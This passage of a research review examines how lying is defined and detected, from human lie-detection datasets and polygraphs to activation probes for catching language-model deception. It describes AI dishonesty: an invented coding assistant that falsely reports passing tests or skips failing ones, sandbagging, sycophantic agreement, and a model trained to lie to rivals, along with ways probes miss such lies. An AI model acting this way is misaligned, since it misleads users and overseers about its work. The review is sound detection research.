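Judgements of misleading statements seem to vary much less between cultures. In *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?*, 3,660 people in ten countries, including China, Japan, Mexico and South Africa, judged statements that were literally true but implied something false, and the pattern of answers was very similar across countries. Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Lying Without Saying Something False?*, likewise found close agreement between 255 people in Russia and 300 in the United Kingdom. These results don't contradict the others, because cultures could agree about speakers who set out to mislead but differ over honest mistakes like the one in Danziger's story.

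Part of the variation may come from vocabulary. Erut (2021), in *Lying*, found that speakers' intentions mattered to judgements of lying in a wide range of communities. But Japanese and Korean have no simple way to distinguish lying from unknowingly saying something false. If a developer translates "Is this a lie?" for annotators in several countries, some may judge only whether the statement is accurate.

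### The definitions used for AI

Definitions written for AI systems differ at least as much, and some cover failures that few people would call lies. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They defined an honest assistant as one that gives accurate information, expresses the right amount of uncertainty, and is open about its own abilities and internal state. A confident mistake does not meet this definition, even if the model fully believes it.

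In the same year, Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as the public standard for AI, partly because people can check whether a statement is true without finding out what the system believes. In MASK, by contrast, Ren and colleagues based the label on the model's belief rather than the facts.

In their survey of research on honest language models, Li and colleagues say that an honest model needs both self-knowledge and self-expression. Self-knowledge means recognising what it knows and what it doesn't, and self-expression means reliably putting what it knows into its answers. A model that can answer a question but gets it wrong when someone words it awkwardly fails at self-expression, although it has no reason to lie and may not recognise that its answer is false.

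The rules that developers publish for their own models are broader still. The constitution that Anthropic released for its Claude models in January 2026 says that Claude should basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. This includes creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, so the doctor's careful answer would break the rule. It also includes white lies, such as claiming to love an unwelcome present, which many people think are harmless or even kind. The rules cover only sincere assertions, so Claude can write a one-sided essay or play a character at a user's request without being dishonest.

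OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec. The 2025 versions say that by default a model should not mislead the user by deliberately making untrue statements or withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. Users can override this default with explicit instructions. A model may also keep confidential instructions private, so withholding information does not always count as deception.

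Both companies therefore apply a broader standard of honesty to their models than the one used in most datasets for training detectors, where each label comes from comparing one statement with one belief. A model could repeatedly break its developer's honesty rules without giving any reply that would be labelled a lie in such a dataset.

### Five replies under four definitions

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A user asks a coding assistant whether its program passed all the tests.

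1. The assistant misreads the log. It says that every test passed, and believes it, but two failed.
2. The assistant knows that two tests failed. It says that every test passed, to make the user think the program works.
3. The assistant skips two tests that it expects to fail. It says, truthfully, "Every test I ran passed," to give the same impression.
4. The assistant believes that two tests failed and says that every test passed, to hide this. It was looking at an old log, and every test did pass.
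5. Two tests failed, and both the user and the assistant know it. The user asks for an example of a lie about the results, and the assistant says that every test passed.

The definitions in the table are simplified. The first includes only the accuracy requirement from Askell and colleagues. The second matches Evans and colleagues' account of honesty. The third adds the intention that Ren and colleagues include in their definition of a lie, and the fourth is close to the two companies' rules.

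| Reply | It is false | The assistant believes it is false | Believed false and meant to deceive | Meant to mislead by any means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Misread log | dishonest | honest | honest | honest |
| 2. Plain lie | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest |
| 3. Skipped tests | honest | honest | honest | dishonest |
| 4. Old log | honest | dishonest | dishonest | dishonest |
| 5. Lie on request | dishonest | dishonest | honest | honest |

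Of the five replies, only the plain lie gets the same label under every definition. A detector that followed the first definition perfectly would label only one of the five correctly under the fourth. The second and third definitions disagree only about the lie told on request, so a collection of examples without such lies could not show which of the two a detector had learned.

These replies are deliberately hard to classify. Most real test sets contain a much larger share of plain cases, and people agree well about those. In Wiegmann and colleagues' study, ratings were close to the top of the scale for all 14 outright lies and close to the bottom for all 14 truthful statements. The fourth view is therefore convincing about borderline cases, but it doesn't show that a detector has nothing to learn from clear ones. However, a model trained to avoid plain lies could still mislead people in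 the ways that the definitions treat differently.

### Options for someone building a dataset

The most common solution is to set one definition and apply it throughout. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, ask only whether the model believes its statement is false. Labellers then know what to look for, and other researchers can check their work. But the resulting detector isn't designed to catch dishonesty that the definition leaves out. A developer who buys a "lie detector" may expect it to catch the assistant that skipped two tests, but under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition it should let that reply pass. Scores from collections with different definitions are also hard to compare.

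A builder who wants to follow ordinary usage could instead show each reply to several people and label it by majority vote, but the label would hide how close the vote was. The hotel manager's claim to own one car and the remark that Paul had been sick both scored above the midpoint, so both might be labelled "lie", although readers nearly all agreed about the first and were widely split on the second. A close vote could also go the other way with a different panel. If 60 per cent of people would call a reply a lie, nearly one in three random panels of five would produce the opposite label.

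A builder also can't fix this by removing a few unusually strict or lenient annotators. None of the 185 people who rated the 14 misleading statements gave them all the same score, and 78 used both ends of the scale. Their verdicts depended on the details of each case, not just on a general view about whether misleading statements are lies.

The third option is to keep the disagreement and train the detector to predict it. If 60 per cent of annotators call a reply a lie, the penalty used in logistic regression becomes

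$$-0.6\log p - 0.4\log(1-p)$$

where *p* is the detector's score. Its slope is −0.6/*p* + 0.4/(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.6, so the detector does best by matching the annotators' split. With natural logarithms the penalty there is 0.67, and it rises to 1.85 if the detector gives a score of 0.99. Under a majority vote the second term disappears, and training pushes the score towards 1 as if everyone had agreed.

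Labelling a borderline reply with the share of people who would call it a lie preserves more information than a single definite label, but estimating that share to within ten percentage points takes about 90 annotators per reply. AUROC and balanced accuracy need every reply to have a definite label, so researchers would have to adapt them or use other measures. A detector's score of 0.6 would also be hard to interpret. It could reflect uncertainty about what the model believes, or a prediction, with no uncertainty about the facts, that six people in ten would call the reply a lie.

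A builder can keep those two kinds of uncertainty apart by having annotators record whether each reply is false, whether the model believes it is false, and whether the model means to mislead, instead of giving the reply a single label of honest or dishonest. Anyone could then work out the labels under any of the four definitions in the table, or train a separate detector for each property. But someone would have to establish the model's intention for every reply, which Smith and colleagues think nobody can yet do reliably.

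## Lies told by people, where the labels are known

In studies of human lying, an experimenter can tell some people to lie and others to tell the truth, so the instructions supply the labels and nobody has to infer what each speaker intended. Smith and colleagues argue that doubtful labels keep researchers from properly testing detectors of AI deception. If reliable labels were enough to produce a good detector, detectors of human lies should work well and keep working when the kind of lie changes. Researchers can check this against about 25 years of attempts to detect human lies.

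### Invented hotel reviews

Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to write one fake hotel review. Each writer was given the name and website of one of 20 Chicago hotels and had up to 30 minutes. The researchers asked writers to imagine that they worked in the hotel's marketing department and that their boss wanted a realistic, flattering review that seemed to come from a customer. For the honest half, the researchers took 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from TripAdvisor. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which they thought more likely to be fake, and matched the honest reviews to the fake ones in length. A later version adds negative reviews, bringing the total to 1,600.

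A classifier that used counts of words, word pairs and some psychological categories of word correctly sorted 89.8 per cent of the original 800 reviews, all from hotels it had not seen in training. Three students who read 160 of the reviews sorted between 53 and 62 per cent correctly. Terms such as "Chicago", "luxury" and "my husband" counted towards a fake, while "bathroom", "floor" and "small" counted towards a real stay. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) suggest that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake because people who only imagine a visit tend to name the city instead of particular places in it.

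The classifier may therefore have found signs of invention, or it may have found some other difference between the two groups of writers, since every fake came from a paid crowd worker and every honest review from a TripAdvisor user. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, a review of 289 reports on detecting human lies from text. About a quarter of those reports used the hotel reviews. The honest labels are also uncertain because, as *Fact or Factitious?* (2020) points out, the researchers only assumed that few of the reviews from websites were fake.

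### Liking and disliking

The *Miami University Deception Detection Database* (Lloyd, Deska and colleagues, 2017) contains 320 videos of 80 speakers, who each made four videos about people they knew. Every speaker both lied and told the truth, which avoids the problem of lies and truths coming from different people.

| | The speaker likes the person | The speaker dislikes the person |
|---|---|---|
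| Professes liking | truth | lie |
| Professes dislike | lie | truth |

In the Miami data, warm words appear in as many lies as truths, and so do harsh words. Recognising the speaker doesn't help either, so a detector that does well on this data must use something less obvious than where the hotel reviews came from.

### How well people do

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time, without training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of truths but only 47 per cent of lies, because people lean towards believing what they hear. One of the students who judged the hotel reviews called fewer than 12 per cent of them fake, although half were fake.

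Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) pooled 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than students.

### What machines achieve on familiar data

Text classifiers detect lies much more accurately than people do. Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4 per cent on collections with equal numbers of truths and lies. Methods in which trained people score a statement by hand, for example for sensory detail, reach about 70 per cent. Because these unrelated methods perform similarly, Loconte and colleagues suggest that accuracy has a ceiling somewhere between 70 and 75 per cent.

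*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the Miami transcripts and the enlarged set of hotel reviews. RoBERTa, in the last row, is a much smaller model from 2019.

| Method | Miami transcripts | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a few solved examples in the prompt | 55.7% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on labelled examples | 57.7% | 92.3% |
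| Gemma 2 9B, after training on labelled examples | 66.6% | 90.3% |
| RoBERTa, after training on labelled examples | 67.9% | 88.1% |

Every method did far worse on the Miami data than on the hotel reviews, although the Miami labels are at least as certain. The fake hotel reviews resemble one another. When Miah and colleagues looked up the ten labelled reviews most similar to a given fake, about seven were also fakes. For the Miami transcripts the figure was about five, as expected if similarity were unrelated to lying. Much of the success on hotel reviews therefore probably comes from how that dataset was created.

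Newer methods have helped surprisingly little. Loconte and colleagues found that large language models, which researchers mostly just prompted for a verdict, scored about one percentage point below simple statistical classifiers. Their search for papers ended in March 2025, so the result doesn't cover models from 2026.

### A test that reached 94 per cent

More recently, in *Lie detection and language models*, the blogger Philosophy bear (2026) fed the Miami transcripts to Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, and trained logistic regressions on its activations, one for professions of liking and one for professions of dislike. Accuracy depended heavily on how much other information the classifier had.

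| What the classifier had | Correct |
|---|---|
| One transcript | 238 of 318 (74.8%) |
| Two transcripts by one speaker, both professing liking or both dislike, exactly one of them a lie | 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%) |
| The same pair, plus the speaker's other two statements with their labels | 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%) |

Guessing would score 50 per cent in every row. Part of the rise from 75 to 87 per cent occurs because picking the lie from a pair is easier than judging a single transcript. If the scores for truths and lies follow bell curves of equal width, a classifier that is right about 75 per cent of the time on single transcripts will pick out the lie in about 83 per cent of random pairs. The rest of the rise may come from comparing speakers with themselves. The author calls the 94 per cent figure provisional, because information about the test statements may have leaked into training.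 To work in the same way, an investigator would also need labelled statements from the suspect, which the author thinks are often obtainable.

ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, chose correctly in only 69.2 per cent of the pairs when the author asked it directly. The transcripts evidently contained more information than the model's verdicts reflected, much as with the probes and self-reports described earlier.

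The classifiers may have been detecting speakers' feelings rather than lies. People who falsely profess liking are hiding dislike, and people who falsely profess dislike are hiding liking. If real feelings slightly colour a speaker's words, a signal for real dislike would point towards lies among professions of liking but towards truths among professions of dislike. A signal for lying would point towards lies in both groups. The author found that the directions for the two groups were unrelated or even slightly opposed, and concluded that the classifiers were picking up feelings. That account predicts opposed directions, so unrelated ones don't fit it perfectly, but they do count against a single signal for lying. Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction reverses in the same way between statements with and without "not".

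A detector of hidden feelings can detect lies in the Miami videos, because its output can be compared with the feelings the speaker openly professes. It would not help detect a lie about where someone was on Tuesday.

### What happens on new data

Like detectors for language models, detectors of human lies do worse on unfamiliar datasets. Loconte and colleagues put the average loss at a small 4.7 percentage points, but that average includes some complete failures. In earlier work they cite, a classifier that recognised false opinions dropped to chance on false statements about people's plans. Only 24 per cent of the classifiers in their review had been tested on a separate dataset.

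Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, suspected that earlier successes in detecting deception came from accidents of data collection, and built a dataset called DeFaBel to test this. Participants saw ten statements, including competing ones such as "Camels store fat in their hump" and "Camels store water in their hump", and picked the one they believed most strongly. They confirmed their choice and gave their reasons. Then they wrote one persuasive text for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The text that argues against the writer's belief is labelled deceptive and the other non-deceptive, whether or not the belief is true.

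None of the verbal cues that psychologists associate with lying correlated significantly with the labels. The researchers measured classifiers by an F1 score, which combines the share of lies caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and averaged it with the same score for truths. Random guessing gives about 0.5. A language model trained on labelled examples scored close to 0.8 on an older collection of sincere and insincere opinions about issues such as euthanasia, but the same kind of model scored near 0.5 on DeFaBel. Prompting larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, did not substantially improve the results.

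The cues were also inconsistent across the older collections. Wording that a standard text-analysis program rates as "authentic" was associated with honesty in two sets of opinions, but with lying in sets of everyday statements and personal plans. A detector that learned this cue from opinions would make systematic mistakes about plans.

The researchers asked DeFaBel's writers to argue a side, so the writers were arguably debating more than lying. By the stricter definitions, an advocate who argues an assigned case deceives nobody. But the older collection of opinions came from a similar request, and classifiers did well on it, so the request doesn't explain why results differed between the two.

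### When a certain label is not enough

Participants may not do what the experimenter asked. People who agree to tell the truth sometimes add false details, and people who agree to lie often borrow from real experiences. Loconte and colleagues found that only 12 per cent of reports used fully checkable statements, such as descriptions of a video or accounts of a staged crime. Another 38 per cent relied on the instruction alone to label statements as true or false. Classifiers scored 5.7 percentage points higher with these uncheckable labels than with checkable ones. Loconte and colleagues suggest that assigning people to groups separates truths from lies more cleanly. The classifiers could also be responding partly to the assignment itself.

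Even when a participant follows the instruction perfectly, the experimenter has given permission to lie, chosen the subject and removed any penalty. Someone hiding a crime has chosen to lie, may have rehearsed, and has a lot to lose. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that signs of lying are stronger in high-stakes conversations, so a detector could do better on real suspects than on volunteers. But truthful suspects are also under strain, and a detector trained on relaxed volunteers has had no examples of truthful people in that state.

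Researchers have tried to raise the stakes while still knowing which statements are lies. Velutharambath and colleagues promised a bonus for convincing texts and told participants that their arguments would appear in a public forum, but the lies remained undetectable. The *Buyer-Seller-Deception-Game dataset* contains 500 videos of a game in which a seller knows the colour of a card and earns money by misleading the buyer about it. The labels are certain and the money is real, but sellers risk only a little income rather than a job or their freedom.

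The stakes are much higher in court, but the labels are much less reliable. Miah and colleagues also used a collection of 121 clips from real trials. Most of the labels are based on verdicts, so speakers count as lying if the court found them guilty and as truthful if it cleared them. Their best system reached 83.5 per cent by combining words, sound and video. However, courts make mistakes, and a guilty defendant can say many true things, so a system trained on verdicts may learn what convinces a court rather than how to recognise lies.

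When the labels are certain, a score can therefore be trusted for the kind of lie in the experiment, but it may not hold for the lies that people want to catch.

### Polygraphs and the Pentagon

Official lie detection usually relies on the polygraph, which records bodily responses such as pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Investigators polygraphed roughly 50 members of the US military's Joint Staff over leaks to journalists, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Pentagon Expands Leak Hunt with Polygraphs* (2026). The interviewee in Federal News Network's *Why agencies still use polygraphs and what a recent failure means* (2026) accepted that the device measures physiology and not truth, but argued that American agencies have no other tool for catching spies, and expected AI to produce a better one.

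As of July 2026, the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces, according to declassified slides and earlier official statements described in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026). Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that such tools lack scientific support, would compound errors and might violate civil liberties.

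When Sternstein asked about these criticisms, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets people for security clearances, replied that its current polygraph research uses no generative AI, large language models, facial coding, microexpressions or voice analysis, but that it would keep monitoring those technologies for later use. The agency did not address the other models on the slides, which scan speech and writing for "deceptive speech" patterns. Classifiers reach about 74 per cent on that task with cooperative volunteers. Biometric Update also found eye-movement lie detection in the agency's budget documents for 2026, though with no new funding.

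According to The Skeptic's *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, the US Transportation Security Administration spent 900 million dollars between 2007 and 2013 training airport staff to spot terrorists by 94 signs, including very brief facial expressions, but never established scientifically that the method worked.

The psychologist Ewout Meijer told The Intercept (2023) that instruments have been able to measure emotion for decades, and that the difficulty is inferring from it whether someone is lying. A strong reaction may come from lying or from a truthful person's fear of not being believed. A defender of eye-movement testing replied that nobody could tell liars from truthful people without some correlation between bodily changes and deception. That is correct, but a confounder also produces a correlation, and the reply doesn't show that the correlation holds when honest people are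 frightened.

### What carries over to language models

People who build AI datasets can easily repeat the flaw in the hotel reviews, for example by writing the lies themselves and letting the model write the honest replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues guarded against this in FIBS by mixing authors, and their balanced yes-or-no questions serve the same purpose as the Miami design. But the Miami result is a warning that a detector can pass a balanced test by detecting something other than dishonesty, so a convincing test must also include lies about quite different subjects.

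The ceiling of 70 to 75 per cent applies to detectors that have only a person's words, so it doesn't carry over to AI models in the same way. A judge that reads a model's transcript also has only words, but a probe can read the model's own activations, which may differ even when an honest and a dishonest reply are identical word for word. Philosophy bear's classifiers also used activations, but those activations came from a model reading someone else's words, so they could contain only what the words conveyed.

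A language model's beliefs are also easier to elicit than a person's, because the model can be asked in a separate conversation, where it has no memory of the lie. People remember what they have just written, and arguing for a claim can change their minds about it, so Velutharambath and colleagues had to ask for beliefs before the writing began.

Meijer's objection still applies to probes, which may respond to an order to deceive just as a polygraph may respond to fear. But researchers can alter a model's activations and see whether its statements change, as Marks and Tegmark did, whereas a polygraph examiner can't remove a suspect's fear and ask the question again.

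## Whether one detector can cover every kind of dishonesty

A model can agree with a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject, deliberately do badly on a test (known as sandbagging), invent a fact, or dodge a question. One detector can catch all of these only if they leave a common trace in the model's activations. Detectors often fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, as Kretschmar and colleagues found with Liars' Bench. The model may have no common representation of dishonesty, in which case each kind needs its own detector. Or it may have one that training on a single kind of lie doesn't isolate, in which case the detector needs more varied training data.

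### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested both explanations, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They began with true and false statements of five kinds.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 is less than 100 | 99 is less than 90 |
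| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

They then added sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its earlier answer to a multiple-choice question to agree with a user who claims a credential, such as a PhD in mathematics. Each lie is paired with an honest case in which the same user names the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone doesn't distinguish the lie from the honest answer.

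The last set, which Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted, separates what is true from what the user expects. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user now expects falsehoods, so they label a false statement honest and a true one a lie.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and inverted lies.

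The failure on inverted lies is hard to interpret because the score was near 0.5. A probe that detected false statements would have ranked these replies backwards and scored near 0, while one that detected broken expectations would have scored near 1. The labels are also open to dispute, because anyone who defines a lie as a statement the speaker believes to be false would reverse them.

The failure on sycophantic lies is stronger evidence against a common signature. The model gave way more often when its first answer was wrong or unsure, so it may sometimes have honestly changed its mind rather than lied. But the results were much the same when the researchers kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, or only those it had answered confidently.

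Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the kinds of dishonesty together, including insider trading, sandbagging and role-played lies. It did about as well on each kind as the best probe trained on a single kind. They concluded that a general direction exists and that narrow training fails to find it.

### General directions, specific directions and those in between

A probe can detect every kind of dishonesty it was trained on without finding anything they have in common. Suppose sycophantic lies move a model's activations one unit along a direction *u*, factual lies move them one unit along *v*, and the two directions are at right angles. A probe with weights *u* + *v* gives both kinds of lie a score of 1 and honest replies a score of 0. If sandbagging moves the activations along a third direction at right angles to both, the probe gives it a score of 0, the same as an honest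 reply. A linear probe reads thousands of activations, so it can combine many such unrelated directions.

Ying and colleagues found the direction that best separated true from false across all the kinds, removed it from the activations, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this to get five general directions at right angles to one another. The first direction was between 85 and 100 per cent accurate, depending on the kind.

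After removing these and other widely shared directions, they trained a separate probe on each kind of truth. The probes still worked well on their own kind but did little better than chance on the others, so the model also has directions specific to one kind. In another experiment, they erased the information that identified one kind of truth and retrained the probes. Some probes then transferred to certain kinds but not others, which is evidence that some directions are shared by only a few kinds.

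Ying and colleagues call this range a truthfulness spectrum. It explains how one study can find a general truth direction and another a separate direction for each kind of dishonesty. But it doesn't show whether the general directions reflect a single notion of dishonesty. They suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones.

They also found a measure that almost perfectly predicts how well a probe transfers. If *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of two probes, and *Σ* records how the activations vary across the test examples, the measure is

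$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those examples. Without *Σ*, the formula gives the ordinary cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the first activation has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.01, and they vary independently, the correlation between the probes' scores is 0.91/1.09, or 0.83. The probes' weights differ only on the activation that hardly changes, so they rank most replies similarly.

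The measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. This is partly to be expected, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a nearly perfect probe must do well too. Calculating the measure requires a probe already trained on the new kind of dishonesty, so a developer can't use it to predict failures on kinds of lie that nobody has collected examples of.

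Two further results suggest that the model relies less on the general direction than on the specific ones. Shifting the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along most of the specific directions made it favour correct answers to factual questions slightly more, while shifting them along the general direction made it favour them slightly less. Training a model to act as an assistant also seems to make it represent sycophancy less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on plain statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original Llama 70B, but only 0.62 in the assistant version.

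### Choosing a probe for each kind of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues varied the pairs of honest and deceptive instructions they used to train a probe. They started from a pair written by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and added 16 for particular kinds of deception, such as white lies, evasion, concealment and forgery. For evasion, the honest instruction asks for a direct answer and the deceptive one tells the model to deflect or change the subject. Another 34 pairs only reworded the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven covered harmless behaviour such as joking.

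Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, training facts, layers and tokens, and calculated how much of the variation in performance each choice explained. The instructions explained about 71 per cent on both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, while the training facts explained only 2.5 per cent on Gemma and 4.5 per cent on Llama. The researchers concluded that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. However, the probes could equally be detecting how a model responds to an order. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice.

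They then tested the probes on ten collections of lies by Gemma.

| How they chose the instructions | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The original general pair | 0.689 |
| One pair for all ten collections, chosen on separate labelled replies | 0.721 |
| The best deception-specific pair for each collection, chosen on its own test labels | 0.797 |

When a model had an incentive to lie about well-known facts, the score rose from 0.374 to 0.697 with instructions about lying under pressure. For sandbagging, it rose less, from 0.518 to 0.657, with instructions about concealment, and remained weak.

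The last row overstates the performance a user would get, because the researchers used the test labels to choose the probe. If 16 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and chance moves each measured score by about 0.04, the highest of the 16 scores will average about 0.77 (assuming the errors are independent), with the extra 0.07 due to chance. The risk is greatest in small collections, and one of the ten had only 54 replies.

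Chance doesn't fully explain the improvement. The probe that scored best on one half of a collection also scored best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. But choosing the best probe still requires labelled lies of the kind in question. A user who has those can train a probe on them directly, and probes trained that way scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections.

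Targeted probes would be most useful to someone who knows what kind of deception to expect but has no examples of it. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues had a model produce each of the 16 kinds of deception on request. The matching probe beat the general one for 12 of the kinds and ranked among the best three for eight. These test lies came from instructions much like those used in training, so they are easier to detect than lies a model tells without being asked.

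A user who doesn't know which kind of dishonesty to expect could run all 16 probes at once. But if each wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest replies, and their mistakes don't overlap, together they wrongly flag 16 per cent.

The probes were also more alike than the title suggests. Those for evasion, exaggeration, forgery, false alarms, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.97. The researchers acknowledge that the targeted probes may partly detect a shared signal of deceptive intent.

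### Sorting lies by motive, belief and form

Whether a detector covers every kind of lie depends on how researchers divide lies into kinds. Moustafa and colleagues kept Liars' Bench's division by motive and belief for their tests. They added another division to the training data, based on whether the lie was an invention, an exaggeration or an omission.

None of the three forms was the best training material in every case. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through Mistral Small, training on inventions worked best for detecting lies in which the model had to persuade the user of something about itself. Training on omissions worked best for both kinds of lie told in a harmful context. At an earlier layer, inventions were best for one of those two kinds and omissions for the other. Moustafa and colleagues propose using several specialised probes and another component to choose between them.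 However, they didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, and each probe learned from only about 1,000 of the added examples.

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told spontaneously, because the situation gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of lie had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for inventions and 0.44 for omissions, where unrelated directions would be close to 0. Probes trained on spontaneous lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed lies. Probes trained on instructed lies scored 0.89 on spontaneous ones, not far below the 0.93 of probes trained on spontaneous lies.

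This is good evidence that the two motives share part of a signature. Probes trained to identify the form of a lie transferred much less well from instructed lies to spontaneous ones. Luikham trained probes on instructed lies to distinguish inventions, omissions and honest replies, but they correctly classified only 16 per cent of spontaneous inventions and 39 per cent of spontaneous omissions.

Other researchers found much worse transfer between the same two motives. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely recognised spontaneous deception. Only 9 per cent of the deceptive test replies were spontaneous for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 4 per cent for a 70-billion-parameter one, so the failure would not have shown in an overall score.

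Even sycophancy may be more than one thing. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed types across 948 situations. A classifier that read only the text could barely tell them apart (57.8 per cent accuracy), but a linear classifier separated their activations perfectly from layer 14 onwards. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares giving way on facts with giving way on opinions, and describes a more unified representation in Gemma 3 12B than in Llama 3.1 8B. Neither result rules out a common signature, because activations can differ along one direction and match along another.

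### Signals that narrow training can miss

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that sycophancy and falsehood share a mechanism. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in 12 open-weight models. He compared how the heads responded to users who stated a wrong answer and users who stated a right one, and to false and true statements. Depending on the model, between 40 and 87 per cent of the heads that responded most strongly to one contrast also responded most strongly to the other.

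In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the shared heads raised the sycophancy rate from 28 to 81 per cent but left accuracy on factual statements almost unchanged. These heads seem to help keep the model from agreeing with mistaken users. Probes trained on the sycophancy contrast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on false statements in three models, but only 0.61 in the smallest. Agreement with opinions, which have no correct answer, used many of the same heads but a nearly unrelated direction.

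These scores don't necessarily contradict the failure that Ying and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. Pandey read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had replied. At that point a signal can show that the user is wrong, but not whether the model will correct the user or give in. Llama 3.3 70B gave in only 3.5 per cent of the time and still had the shared heads, so a detector built on this signal would flag many honest corrections. The experiment supports a common signal that a statement is false, but not a common signal that the model is lying.

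Training a probe on a narrow set of examples can make a signal look absent when it is present. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret digit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the secret digit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations may have learned either one. With a rival they are always opposite, and a probe that perfectly tracks the expected answer scores 0 as a detector of the digit.

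One version of Gemma 2 9B was trained through rewards to lie to every rival. On this model, a probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006, while a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

The game supports the idea that narrow training can miss a general signal, but it is a very simple case. The digit is in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the input. Jayabahu also trained the second probe on about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from rivals, and trained it to recover the digit rather than to recognise a lie.

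### What would separate the two explanations

Researchers could separate the explanations by training probes on two, four and eight kinds of lie, then testing each probe on kinds left out of its training. If the model has a shared representation of dishonesty, scores on the unseen kinds should rise as the number of training kinds grows, approaching those of probes trained on them directly. If it has none, probes should still do well on the kinds they were trained on but not improve on new ones.

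Testing a detector on lies about new topics isn't enough to show that it can recognise other kinds of dishonesty. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, scored a perfect 1.000 on other subjects, such as science. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short, direct question, so the probes may have recognised the prompt. A better test needs lies with a different motive and different wording from those in training, along with honest replies that read the same as the lies.

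Al Zami and colleagues ran a small version of this test on Llama 3.3 70B, using five datasets from Liars' Bench and one of instructed statements. Probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes trained on five averaged 0.850 on the one left out. Most of the remaining shortfall came from the dataset in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Without it, the average was 0.915.

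The improvement favours a common signal, at least among lies that a prompt invites. But a confounder shared by several of the sets, such as the effect of being told to deceive, could also explain it. None of the six sets contained sycophantic lies, the kind on which Ying and colleagues' probes failed. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction from sycophantic and non-sycophantic characters, none of them deceptive. It averaged 0.936 when they left out the set about hazardous knowledge, the best result of any detector they compared. This hints that sycophancy and other lies have something in common, but the characters also differ in manner, and the direction may reflect that.

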